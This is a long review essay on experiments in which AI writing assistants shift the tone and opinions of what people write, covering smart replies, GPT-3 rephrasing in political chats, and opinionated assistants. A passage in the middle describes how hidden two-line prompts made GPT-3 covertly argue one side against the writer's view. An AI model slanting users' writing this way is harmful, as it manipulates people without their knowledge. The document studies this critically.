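| Google's replies versus negative replies | 0.323 | .018 |
| Google's replies versus positive replies | not given | .61 |
| Google's replies versus no replies | not given | .58 |

The experiment clearly shows that the sentiment of the suggestions affects the sentiment of the chat, but not that Google's replies made chats more positive than they would have been without any suggestions. Hohenstein and colleagues point to the similar results for Google's replies and the all-positive set as a sign that commercial smart replies lean positive. But the two could have had similar results without either raising the scores much, and the negative replies may have produced most of the gap by lowering them.

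The researchers also used a second program to count emotional words, adding positive and negative ones together. Chats with negative replies scored lower than chats with none (d = 0.454), which means they contained less emotional language overall, not necessarily more negative language. "No you are not", for example, is disagreeable but contains no emotional words. The 2021 version of the paper treated this count as confirmation of the sentiment results, while the published version more cautiously calls it a precursor to them.

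The first experiment found a rise from Google's replies, but the second did not. The rise was 0.026, small enough that a similar experiment could miss it. The instructions also differed. In the second experiment, the researchers told people with smart replies that artificial intelligence would suggest them, and told the others they were using a standard messaging system. Knowing about the AI might have changed how people wrote, which would make the two groups harder to compare.

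### Inserted replies and typed messages

A chat's average sentiment score can rise because someone taps the suggested reply "I like it" instead of typing something less positive. It can also rise because the suggestions, or the partner's cheerful messages, put people in the mood to type more positively. Only the second effect would extend to sentences that no program had suggested.

The inserted smart replies could account for the whole rise in the first experiment. If one message in seven is a smart reply and the average goes up by 0.026, those replies would need to score about 0.18 higher than the messages they replaced (0.026 / 0.143). The difference in score between "The food was okay" and "The food was good" is slightly larger than that.

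Hohenstein and colleagues tested this by scoring only the messages people typed, not the smart replies. They could separate the two because tapping a smart reply sent it immediately, unedited. Typed and suggested text are harder to separate in email. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies on phones, cites a finding by Robertson and colleagues that people edited a large fraction of the replies an assistant suggested.

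In the second experiment, almost no difference in sentiment remained between the four groups when the smart replies were excluded and only typed messages were compared (p = .78). The positive and negative suggestions evidently changed the sentiment of the chats because people sent them, and had little effect on what people typed themselves.

The results of the first experiment are less clear. Among people who had the buttons, the rise shrank from 0.026 to 0.019 and was no longer statistically significant (p = .18). The paper takes this to mean that merely seeing suggestions did not affect what people typed. That may be right, but the smaller rise is nearly three quarters of the original, so the experiment was probably too small to tell whether users' own typing changed.

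The partners' typing did seem to change. When the researchers excluded smart replies from the score, the estimated effect of a partner's smart replies on a person's messages rose slightly, from 0.178 to 0.208 (p = .031). That is, people typed more positively when their partner sent more smart replies, which makes sense because people often match the tone of the messages they receive. But the estimate is imprecise, and values from near zero to about twice as large would also fit the data. The second experiment gave both people the same replies and should have picked up some of this effect, yet it found no difference in the typed text.

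The findings of a smaller Stanford study changed in a similar way between its preliminary and final results. Hannah Mieczkowski recruited 35 pairs of strangers, and one person in each pair had to explain to the other how to arrange ten complicated shapes. In half of the pairs, the person explaining had to use Google's smart replies. *When AI Writes Your Email*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports preliminary results that the suggestions were overwhelmingly positive and that the people who used them wrote more positively. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (Diamond, 2024) reports that in the finished study, the positive lean did not carry over to messages people composed themselves.

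The evidence suggests that AI suggestions shift sentiment mainly by inserting their own text into the conversation, and there is some evidence that partners echo that sentiment in their replies. If that is correct, the size of the effect depends mostly on how much suggested text people accept. The effect was hard to detect when suggestions made up 14.3% of messages. An assistant that wrote half of someone's messages with the same lean would shift the average by more than three times as much, even if the person's own sentences never changed.

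### How partners judged each other

After the chat in the first experiment, participants answered seven questions about how cooperative the conversation had been and rated how well adjectives such as "kindhearted" and "shy" described their partner. The researchers combined the adjective ratings into scores for affiliation (roughly, warmth toward others) and dominance. Participants also read a definition of smart replies and guessed how often their partner had used them.

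Using the same method as before, Hohenstein and colleagues found that a person's actual use of more smart replies led their partner to rate them as more cooperative (p = .018) and feel more affiliation toward them (p = .007). The coefficient for cooperation, 15.66, is again for someone who sends only smart replies. At the usual rate of 14.3%, the effect is about 2.2 points on a scale that would run from 7 to 49 if the researchers added up the seven answers, as the size of the coefficient implies. Ratings of dominance did not change detectably.

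The paper suggests that the change in language explains the better ratings, and positive replies may well make a partner seem more cooperative. Speed could also have helped, since people with the buttons answered faster and a prompt partner may seem more interested in the task. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the buttons changed both the language and the speed of replies.

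Suspected use had the opposite association to actual use. The more people believed that their partner had used smart replies, the less cooperative, less warm and more dominant they found that partner, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. People were poor at guessing, as the correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, which means that actual use accounted for about 5% of the variation in the guesses. Many people must therefore have been blamed for smart replies they hadn't sent.

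This association doesn't prove that suspicion made people judge their partners harshly. The researchers assigned the buttons at random but could not do the same with suspicion, which they asked about only after the chat. Someone who had just talked to a cold or distracted partner might decide afterwards that a machine had written the answers.

Experiments in which readers are told whether a sender used AI avoid this problem. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people read a message and described their first impression of the sender, and the researchers scored the sentiment of these descriptions. The average score was 0.110 when the researchers told readers that a human had written the message and 0.029 when they said that AI had (d = 0.26). It was 0.099 when they said only that the sender might have used AI, which was not significantly different from the human condition, and 0.114 when they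 said nothing about AI. Telling readers that AI wrote a message clearly worsens their impression of the sender somewhat, but the mere possibility of AI use seems to have very little effect.

One reason for the damage may be that readers learn less about the sender from a message with an AI label. An apology normally suggests that the sender is considerate, but readers can't be sure of that if software helped to write it. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this idea with apologies and accusations, each with or without an AI label. Readers judged how strongly they associated the message with warm people and with cold people, and they found the labelled messages less informative about the sender's moral character. The label could also protect senders, because a labelled accusation would reflect less badly on them.

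Not every study finds a penalty. Diamond showed 26 people, mostly university students in technical subjects, 18 text messages with random labels, and the labels did not significantly change how they rated the tone. But the sample was small, and Diamond asked about the message, not the sender. Readers can find a message friendly and still think less of the sender for getting help with it.

When people know AI tools are around, they also suspect non-users of using them. At the end of the experiment by Møller and colleagues, participants said which members of their group they thought had used AI. They named 43.6% of the others in groups with suggested replies and still named 13.8% in control groups, where the platform offered no AI tool.

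These results are compatible. Smart replies improve a partner's impression of the sender as long as they pass for ordinary messages, which they usually do. If an app labeled them, the sender might make a worse impression than without them.

*AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020) also offers some evidence that people use the AI as a scapegoat. According to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*, 113 students used Google's messaging app Allo to chat with someone they took for another participant but who was a researcher following a script. When the conversation went badly, the students shifted some of the blame from their partner to the AI. Suspecting that AI wrote a message makes the sender seem less warm, but it might therefore also soften a quarrel, because the recipient can blame the app for hurtful words.

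### Rephrased messages in arguments about guns

Smart replies save typing, and their positive lean is a side effect. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) deliberately tried to change the tone of a conversation. They wanted to help political opponents feel understood by the other side, without persuading anyone.

In October 2022, researchers had 1,574 Americans chat online about gun laws. They paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict. They then randomly assigned each pair to an ordinary chat or to one in which only one person had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3.

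When the person with the assistant tried to send a message longer than four words, the program held it back and displayed three alternatives. One restated the partner's point to show that the writer had heard it. Another affirmed that the partner's view was legitimate, for example by acknowledging how much they cared about the issue. The third made the message more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it, or keep the original. The program did this at every other turn, whether the message was rude or already friendly.

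By the authors' count, people accepted 1,798 of 2,742 suggestions, or about two-thirds. The exact rate is a little uncertain because the text analysis covers 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798. Polite versions made up 40% of the accepted suggestions, and the other two kinds made up 30% each. Either way, people accepted these suggestions far more readily than they tapped smart replies, perhaps because the suggestions already contained what they wanted to say.

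An advantage of this design over the smart-reply experiments is that people wrote their own message first, so the researchers had the exact text that each suggestion replaced. The rephrased messages contained more hedging, agreement, positive emotion and acknowledgment of the other person than the originals, and they used "I" more often. The topics, such as background checks and school safety, stayed the same, but the tone was friendlier.

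After the chat, participants rated how well their partner had understood and respected them. In pairs where the assistant intervened at least once, the partners of the people who used it rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in comparable chats without the assistant. The users' own ratings were not higher, which is unsurprising because the rephrasings made the partner feel heard but did nothing similar for the user.

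The team also measured "democratic reciprocity," the willingness to respect political opponents and let them argue their case. Partners scored about 2.5 points higher after one or more rephrasings and about 6 points higher when the chat included all four planned rephrasings. The users' scores rose by a similar amount. Perhaps sending a respectful message makes people a little more respectful, even when a program worded it.

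The larger number needs some caution. Only 698 people, or 44%, were in chats that lasted long enough for four rephrasings. Argyle and colleagues compared them with people in ordinary chats of the same length, which is fair only if the assistant did not affect who stayed. If it kept some irritable people talking who would otherwise have left, or annoyed others into leaving, the two groups would not be comparable. Several tests by the researchers supported the assumption that it had no such effect. The estimates that include everyone, regardless of chat length, do not depend on this assumption.

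The experiment also can't show which part of the rewrite helped. Positive emotion, agreement and acknowledgment all rose, and a partner may care more about an accurate summary of their argument than about cheerful words. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used a language model to vary such features separately in political messages, then judged the replies written by people in the United States and Britain. A better tone, reasons for the writer's view and a willingness to compromise each improved the replies. Together they made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely. Here the effect did extend to text that people wrote themselves, probably because they had better messages to answer.

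Suggestions can also help in conversations where the two people are not opponents. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which an assistant made suggestions to people answering others who needed emotional support. Their answers expressed more empathy than those of a control group, and the gain was largest among people who had found it hard to respond with empathy. As with the smart replies, the text became warmer, but that doesn't show that the writers felt warmer.

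Argyle and colleagues contacted their participants again nearly three months later and found no sign that the effects had lasted. This is no surprise after a single chat of about a dozen messages. People who used such an assistant every day might show a more lasting change, or they might get used to the polite phrases and stop noticing them.

Opinions about gun laws moved slightly during the chats, but no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle's team had hoped for this result and had designed the rephrasings to leave each writer's position unchanged. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues also found no change in political attitudes. This is reassuring about an assistant that only adjusts tone, but we can learn little from it about one that suggests arguments for stricter gun laws to every user.

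## Posts about social media written with an opinionated assistant

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues built two opinionated writing assistants. One mostly suggested arguments that social media is good for society, and the other mostly suggested arguments that it is bad. People wrote a post on that question with one of the assistants or with none, and later answered a survey about their own opinion.

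The 1,506 participants were adults in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each saw a page that looked like a Reddit discussion and wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers chose this topic because people could easily discuss it and few would have views too entrenched for a real discussion. They randomly assigned 508 people to the favourable assistant, 491 to the critical one, and 507 to a control group that wrote unaided.

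### How hidden prompts kept GPT-3 on one side

Both assistants made inline suggestions. When a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the program sent the text so far to GPT-3, and a suggestion of at least two sentences soon began to appear in grey, letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

A language model continues the text it receives, which is called the prompt. To give the model an opinion, the researchers began the prompt with an instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society, followed by the writer's post. The writer couldn't see the instruction.

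A single hidden instruction worked until a writer argued firmly for the other side. GPT-3 then continued the writer's argument instead of following the instruction, because after several sentences about bullying, for example, the most likely next sentence is another complaint. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the last sentence the writer had typed: "One sentence continuing the essay explaining why social media is good" (or "bad").

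Suppose Maya is using the favourable assistant and types, "Teenagers compare themselves with strangers all day. It makes them miserable." GPT-3 receives the first instruction, Maya's first sentence, the second instruction and then her last sentence. It might continue, "But it also helps them find friends who share their interests." Maya sees this continuation but not the instructions, so it reads like the next step in her argument.

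The researchers also tried training a separate version of the model for each side, as in the film-review studies, but those versions did not argue consistently for the intended side. Prompting the model with two lines of plain English worked better. Anyone with access to the model could have written those lines, and Jakesch and colleagues worry that their results might encourage people to do so for commercial or political ends.

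To check the slant, they had people label a sample of the suggestions. Of the full sentences the model suggested, 86% took the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model completed a sentence the writer had begun, 62% of the completions took the intended side and another 19% argued that social media is both good and bad. As with the restaurant keyboard, the words already written limited the slant.

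### What people argued in their posts

To measure expressed opinion rather than sentiment, the researchers split the posts into 9,223 sentences and had 500 people judge them, 25 each. The judges marked whether a sentence argued that social media is good for society, bad, both, or neither. For example, a sentence saying that social media "helps to create a sense of community" counted as good, and one linking it to bullying and suicides counted as bad.

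One or two judges gave each sentence one of four labels. When two judges labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84.1% of the time. Because some labels were much more common than others, two people labelling at random would have agreed about a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.76, so the judges were reliable enough for comparing large groups of sentences.

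| Group | Sentences arguing "good" | Sentences arguing "bad" | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable assistant | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| No assistant | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Critical assistant | 18% | 53% | 29% |

(The paper's text gives 38% for critical sentences in the control group, but the four shares listed there add up to about 105%. The 36% comes from the paper's chart and fits the other results better.)

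Each assistant raised the share of sentences supporting its side by 17 percentage points, which is roughly one extra sentence in an average post of about six. Both assistants also made posts more one-sided, since fewer sentences argued both positions or neither.

Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. But the percentages give smaller ratios, 1.6 for the favourable assistant (45% against 28%) and about 1.5 for the critical one (53% against 36%).

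The explanation is that the figures come from a logistic regression, a statistical method that compares odds instead of probabilities. If p is the probability of something, its odds are

odds = p / (1 − p)

In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 72% did not, so the odds were 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39. Multiplying by 2.04 gives odds of 0.79. To turn these back into a probability, we divide the odds by one plus the odds:

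0.79 / 1.79 = 0.44

That is almost exactly the 45% in the table. If the favourable assistant had doubled the probability, 57% of the sentences would have argued that social media is good. For the critical assistant, the same calculation turns 36% into 53%, which also matches the table. The reported figures must therefore be odds ratios.

Odds ratios are close to ratios of probabilities when an outcome is rare, but they exaggerate the difference when it is common. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives an example from an arthritis drug trial in which 59% of patients on the drug improved, compared with 26% on a placebo. The odds ratio was 4.0, but patients on the drug were only 2.2 times as likely to improve.

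A Cornell University article, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), said that people with a biased assistant were "twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant". This treats the odds as probabilities, a mistake that *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* warns the news media often make with odds ratios. It also changes the unit from sentences to paragraphs, although the judges never rated whole paragraphs.

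The paper's 95% confidence interval for the first odds ratio, 1.83 to 2.30, also needs some caution. A rough calculation that treats all the sentences as independent gives nearly the same interval, but they aren't independent, because each person wrote several and someone who likes social media will probably say so more than once. An interval that accounted for this would be wider, though with about 500 people in each group it would still be well above 1, the value for no effect.

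### Accepting suggestions to save effort

Participants received a fixed $1.50, so anyone who finished sooner earned more per hour. They might have accepted sentences they didn't believe just to finish faster. If so, the results would apply more to paid online work than to people who want to express an opinion.

On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. They wrote part of another 25%, usually by starting a sentence that the assistant finished, and accepted 11.5% whole. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, while for one in ten the assistant wrote more than three quarters of the post.

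To test whether haste explained the effect, the researchers compared fast and slow writers. They scored each sentence +1 if it argued that social media is good, −1 if it argued that it is bad, and 0 otherwise, then averaged the scores. Overall, each assistant moved the average about 0.29 towards its own side compared with the control group. The effect size was 0.5, which is medium by the usual convention, though the paper calls it large.

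The gap was 0.38 among people who took less than 160 seconds and still 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. Five sentences don't take that long to type, so Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience made the effect larger but was not its only cause.

This is reasonable, but writing time is only an indirect sign of how much care someone took, and the researchers did not assign people to write quickly or slowly. Accepting suggestions saves typing, so people who accepted many would tend to be among the fast writers even if they had read every word. A slow writer may still accept a sentence because writing one is more work.

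The accepted text could account for most of the difference by itself. Suppose that the suggestions people accepted were as slanted as those in the labelled sample, and that the sentences they replaced would have been evenly divided between the two sides. If we count every suggestion that did not take the assistant's side as 0, the shift in the average would be

0.115 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.62 ≈ 0.25

The first part comes from sentences accepted whole and the second from sentences accepted in part. If all the suggestions that were neither on the assistant's side nor balanced argued against that side, the result falls to about 0.20. Either way, the result is a large part of the observed 0.29.

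The true contribution of accepted text was probably somewhat smaller, because people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its text and would often have written something similar anyway. They wrote 59% of their sentences without accepted text, compared with 72% for people on the other side. Any shift that accepted text doesn't explain must come from changes in what people typed themselves. The second smart-reply experiment found almost no change of that kind, but *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) later found suggested topics in the self-written text from the sessions described here.

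### Opinions in the survey afterwards

A person can add someone else's sentence to a post without changing their mind, so the researchers also measured attitudes by asking participants, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" They avoided asking this directly after the writing task so that participants wouldn't feel their answer had to match their post.

| Group | Yes | Neutral | No |
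|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable assistant | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| No assistant | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| Critical assistant | 26% | 33% | 41% |

The favourable assistant raised the share of people who said yes by 10 percentage points (effect size d = 0.22, p < .001). The critical assistant shifted answers the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19, p < .005). Apart from chance differences between the groups, the favourable assistant must have changed the answers of at least about one person in ten. It could have changed more if some people moved in the opposite direction and offset others.

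The control group also wrote a post about social media, so thinking and writing about the topic can't explain the difference. This is stronger evidence of a change in attitude than the star ratings in the much smaller restaurant study.

The effect on attitudes looks less than half as large as the effect on the posts, but the two numbers are hard to compare. A post's score averages several sentences, while the survey result comes from one question with three possible answers. Such a question can miss small changes, such as when someone becomes a little less critical but still answers no.

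The survey also doesn't show how deep the change went. Someone who has just written that social media brings people together may say yes a few minutes later partly to be consistent. Jakesch and colleagues did not follow people up, so they don't know how long the effect lasted. In their discussion of the study's ethics, they say it was probably temporary and no greater than what people ordinarily experience from advertising. This is a guess, though it seems likely after one short task.

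Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked what the study was about, most said opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants. Only about 14% mentioned that it might be testing whether the assistant affected opinions. Deliberate cooperation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain part of it, since the effect is only about 10 percentage points.

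The researchers looked at how the posts developed to see whether the assistants persuaded people gradually. People in the control group tended to write two positive sentences, then two critical ones, then a critical conclusion. People with the critical assistant followed the same general order but were more negative from the first sentence, while those with the favourable assistant were more positive throughout.

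Jakesch and colleagues argue that if new information had convinced people, the posts should have drifted further towards the assistant's side as they went on. The lack of such a drift is some evidence against that explanation, but accepted text shifts a post from the beginning whether or not the writer believes it, which could hide a gradual change in what the writer thinks. The researchers consider several other explanations for the change in attitude, but their experiment was not designed to separate them.

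### Whether writers noticed the slant

After the opinion survey, people who had used an assistant answered questions about it. The researchers grouped them by whether they seemed to have agreed with the assistant's position before writing.

| Opinion before writing | Suggestions were "balanced and reasonable" | They were not | Assistant was knowledgeable | Assistant inspired or changed their argument |
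|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same side as the assistant | 80% | 10% | 84% | 34% |
| Neutral | 64% | 16% | 69% | 23% |
| Opposite side | 52% | 30% | 66% | 20% |

Only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant noticed its slant, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. People who reviewed films with GPT-2 also rarely noticed a bias close to their own view. More surprisingly, over half of the people who disagreed with the assistant found its suggestions balanced, even though it had instructions to argue against their view whenever they paused.

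The wording of the question may have made people look less observant than they were, because they had to judge whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" in a single answer. Someone could find the arguments for social media reasonable, notice that there were none against it, and still agree with the statement. The experiment therefore shows that few people objected to the slant, but not exactly how many failed to notice it.

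The last column has a similar problem, because an assistant can inspire an argument without changing anyone's position. People who agreed with the assistant and accepted more of its text were more likely to say it had affected their argument, but even among them, 47% disagreed that it had.

Jakesch and colleagues use the term "latent persuasion" for the way a language model can change its users' opinions by producing some views more often than others. Unlike ordinary persuasion, it may not involve a message that someone composes and delivers to an audience, and users help write the words that persuade them. Waldron quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that writing with an assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" because it feels like expressing one's own thoughts.

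The idea builds on research into nudges, which influence what people do by making one option easier than another, for example by making it the default. A writing assistant can similarly make one opinion easier to express. People can usually see which option is the default, but an assistant's slant is harder to notice. A single suggested sentence praising social media looks harmless and may well be true, so the slant may only become visible across thousands of suggestions to different people.

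According to Jakesch and colleagues, latent persuasion can also happen by accident, because a model may pick up an opinion from its training text without its developers intending it or even knowing. The experiment didn't test this, since the researchers chose the two opinions themselves.

### One topic and two strong slants

The most obvious gap in the design is that it had no neutral assistant. The control group wrote without suggestions, so comparisons with it can't separate the effect of having an assistant from the effect of the assistant's slant. Even neutral suggestions might, for example, make people argue more confidently for whatever view they favour.

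The two assistants can also be compared with each other, because they ran on the same model with the same buttons and timing and differed only in their hidden instructions. Among people with the favourable assistant, 45% later said that social media is good for society, compared with 26% among those with the critical one. Merely having an assistant can't explain this difference of 19 percentage points. The figures for posts written with the two assistants also differed from the control group's by equal amounts in opposite directions, which suggests that having an assistant did not in itself favour either side.

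The experiment had no neutral assistant as a point of reference for everyday tools, so it doesn't show how GPT-3 would have behaved without the hidden instructions. It might have leaned one way on social media, or it might have followed whatever each writer said first. In the second case, it could have strengthened people's existing opinions, moving the two camps apart without changing the average.

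The researchers chose a strong slant to learn what such an assistant could do. The second hidden instruction steered the model back to its assigned opinion whenever a writer disagreed, whereas an ordinary assistant would usually go along with the writer. The suggestions were also long and appeared after even a short pause. A product with a weaker slant and fewer suggestions would probably have a smaller effect, but we can't calculate how much smaller because both assistants in the study were extreme.

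Social media was also a topic on which a few sentences might move many people, because opinions in the control group were almost evenly split, with about a third of people neutral. People with long-held views on abortion are unlikely to be as flexible. Waldron reports that a repeat of the experiment on a different topic also swayed participants, but gives no figures and doesn't name the topic.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions beforehand because they feared that people who had just stated a view would feel committed to it. Instead, they asked at the end whether participants had thought social media was good for society before taking part. This is a problem because the assistants affected these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly two thirds of the effect on current opinions.

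Some people who came to agree with the assistant apparently believed, or at least said, that they had agreed with it all along. They would then be in the wrong group in the table above. Someone the critical assistant had persuaded might be counted among those whose existing view it had supported, and would probably also have missed its slant. This could explain part of the gap between 10% and 30%.

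The main results compare randomly assigned groups, so they don't depend on these recollections. But the experiment can't show whose opinions changed. The 10-point rise could have come from neutral people who made up their minds, from critics who became neutral while neutral people became supporters, or from a few critics who became supporters. To find out, researchers would need to ask people's opinions before they write, as later experiments did. Cornell researchers have since built on this work with a study of autocomplete, which Scientific American covered.

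Jakesch and colleagues point out that their design may understate assistants' influence in one respect, because each person used theirs for a single post. People use real assistants for months, and what they write reaches other readers and may later become training text for new models. Under those conditions, even a weak slant could have an effect that adds up. The effect could also wear off as people learn to recognise the arguments an assistant keeps making. The task took an average of 5.9 minutes, which is too short to show which is more likely.

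## How suggested ideas enter a text, seen in replayed writing sessions

The logs from the social media experiment record every keystroke and suggestion, but not what a writer was about to say when a suggestion appeared. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat and colleagues asked writers about this directly. They had 19 people in the United States and Britain write on the same question with either the favourable or the critical assistant, and interviewed each by video straight afterwards.

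During the interview, the writer watched a replay of the session so that they didn't have to rely on memory alone. The interviewer paused it when a suggestion appeared, or when the writer accepted, changed or rejected one, and asked what the writer had been thinking and planning at that moment.

From these accounts, Bhat and colleagues describe three stages. The writer notices a suggestion, keeps it if they broadly agree with it, and then adapts it to their own voice and experience. The researchers call this reactive writing, because people find ideas by responding to suggestions instead of searching their own memory first.

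### From a suggestion to the writer's own words

One participant, P15, meant to write "more on the positives" of social media. The critical assistant suggested sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment, none of which P15 had planned to mention. P15 accepted some of the sentences, despite their negativity, because "they weren't wrong". Leaving them unchanged felt like copying, so P15 reworded them and described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently."

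The assistant could change a plan like this partly because of when its suggestions appeared. They came after a pause in typing, usually of about two seconds, and writers often pause to work out what to say next. P6, a trained writer, described stopping to compose a thought and then seeing a sentence on the screen: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." P6 tried to type fast enough to prevent suggestions from appearing.

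In the logs of the original experiment, people with an assistant had suggestions on their screens for about 110 seconds. For people who wrote unaided, the researchers simulated when suggestions would have appeared and got only 72 seconds. People with an assistant probably spent the extra time, roughly 40 seconds, reading and judging suggestions. This would explain why they took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner (in about 250 seconds instead of 269).

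Most writers had low standards for the suggestions they read. P7 accepted sentences that "didn't contradict" the argument, while admitting they weren't what P7 would have written. Good prose also made suggestions easier to accept. P1 took the vocabulary as a sign that the assistant knew the subject, and after about four sentences began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end.

A writer can agree with every sentence an assistant suggests and still end up with a post that misrepresents their overall view. Someone who thinks social media does more good than harm can also believe that harassment is a real problem, that false news spreads quickly and that some teenagers are miserable online. If the assistant suggests only sentences like these and the writer accepts them, the post can be far more critical of social media than the writer is.

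The third stage makes the borrowed idea harder to recognise. P7 accepted "overall, social media is good for society" but deleted "overall" because they were unsure that the good outweighed the bad. P7 also found the accepted sentences too generic and explained how social media connects people by adding personal experience, which became evidence for the assistant's claim.

People sometimes took a topic from a suggestion even when they rejected the opinion in it. P5, who was given the favourable assistant and disagreed with it, wanted to argue against the points it suggested. P12 also wrote about a suggested topic to argue against the suggestion. Some of the film reviewers had similarly turned suggested compliments into complaints.

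The interviews are limited because people can't know what they would have written without the assistant. P16 said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind unaided, and that may be right. But in the original experiment, people who wrote unaided also tended to turn from praise to criticism, so P15 might have mentioned harassment anyway. The interviewer also asked mostly about the suggestions, which could have made them seem more important than they were at the time.

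### Why writers felt in control

Most of the 19 writers felt fully in control, because they could reject a suggestion or change it later. P2 admitted having "deviated from my original neutral stance" but was comfortable with it, since nothing had forced the change. P7 denied being influenced at all, pointing out that they had rejected some suggestions.

P7's reason does not rule out an effect from the suggestions that P7 accepted. Writers controlled which sentences stayed in the text, but not which ideas the assistant offered, and they could not see the ideas it left out. Three of the 19 found the assistant intrusive, and one of them, P5, noticed that its suggestions were skewed.

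In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing more about how a writing assistant works makes people more careful. The 48 participants, who had little experience of such tools, each wrote a cover letter with an assistant whose suggestions sometimes contained deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. Beforehand, half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched a longer one that also explained how it worked.

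The two groups reported similarly high levels of control and ownership. When asked why, they mentioned being able to request suggestions when they wanted, reject them and edit the text. Knowing how the assistant worked seems to have mattered much less. But people who had seen the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors (d = 0.67).

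Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much, but the result could easily be due to chance. In their pilot study with eight people, the difference went the other way, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had seen the longer video and 22% of those accepted by the other group. It is safer to conclude that people can feel in control without checking the text. If some people let through spelling mistakes that they knew the assistant was making, a one-sided choice of topics should be even easier to miss.

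Bhat and colleagues suggest that assistants show text at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put suggestions that might change the topic or the argument in a sidebar. Writers could then finish a thought before looking at those suggestions.

### Tracing 20 topics through the logs

To see whether ideas spread in this way among a larger number of people, Bhat and colleagues analysed the logs of the original experiment. They removed incomplete and unusual sessions, which left 1,291 of the 1,506: 462 without an assistant, 423 with the favourable one and 406 with the critical one. They used topics as a stand-in for ideas and found them in several steps:

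1. They took 30% of the text, both people's writing and the assistant's suggestions, and split it into sentences.
2. For each sentence, the language model GPT-3.5 proposed up to three topics with short descriptions. This produced several thousand topics.
3. A clustering program sorted similar descriptions into 40 groups.
4. Two researchers merged and split these groups by hand until they had 20 topics. For example, "anxiety" and "depression" became part of "mental health".
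5. A newer model, GPT-4o, divided the text and suggestions into segments and gave each segment one of the 20 topics or none.

A sentence saying that social media makes teenagers lonely and exposes them to bullying would count towards two topics. The researchers left out segments that fit no topic, such as "Social media is good for society."

The critical assistant often mentioned addiction, bullying and loneliness, while the favourable one tended to mention global connections and news. People's posts tended towards the same topics as the assistant they used. For example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text that people wrote with it.

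Some of this is unavoidable, because accepting a suggested sentence about addiction adds that topic to the post. The researchers therefore repeated each calculation using only the words people had typed themselves.

| Link between suggestions and text | All text | Self-written words only |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in topic frequency explained by the suggestions (R²) | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion seen on it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
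| Odds ratio for writing about a topic after seeing any suggestion on it | 3.97 | 1.65 |

In the second row, each suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.5 more words on it in the finished post, almost two of which people had typed themselves. So about 44% of the association remained after text accepted from suggestions was excluded.

The odds ratios in the last row can again make the change in probability seem larger than it is. For example, if 20% of the people who saw no suggestion about privacy wrote about privacy, an odds ratio of 3.97 would mean that about 50% of those who saw such a suggestion did. For self-written words, an odds ratio of 1.65 would mean a rise from 20% to about 29%.

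The 85% in the first row comes from 40 averages, one for each topic with each assistant. Averaging over hundreds of people removes most of the differences between individuals, so the figure doesn't mean that the suggestions almost determined what each person wrote.

### Suggestions that follow the writer

In the table, a suggestion on a topic is associated with almost two more of the writer's own words about it. The suggestion may not have caused all of that difference, because writers also influenced what was suggested. GPT-3 continued whatever the writer had typed, so a writer who brought up bullying was likely to get a suggestion about bullying.

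Suppose Omar types, "My sister was bullied online for a year." The assistant then suggests a sentence about the harm bullying does, and Omar ignores it. The researchers added up words and suggestions over the whole session without requiring the suggestion to come first, so their analysis would count one suggestion about bullying and eight self-written words about it, even though Omar wrote those words before the suggestion appeared.

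Some of the association must come from cases like this, but the table can't show how much. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge their work is "not strictly causal". The topics also don't indicate which side a writer took, so P5's counterarguments would count the same as an enthusiastic elaboration.

The comparison between the groups is more reliable because people were assigned to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and what they would have written anyway can't explain the difference. But this comparison includes the suggested sentences they accepted. To separate the two explanations, one would compare only the words people typed themselves, for example by checking whether the group with the critical assistant typed more about addiction than the group without an assistant.

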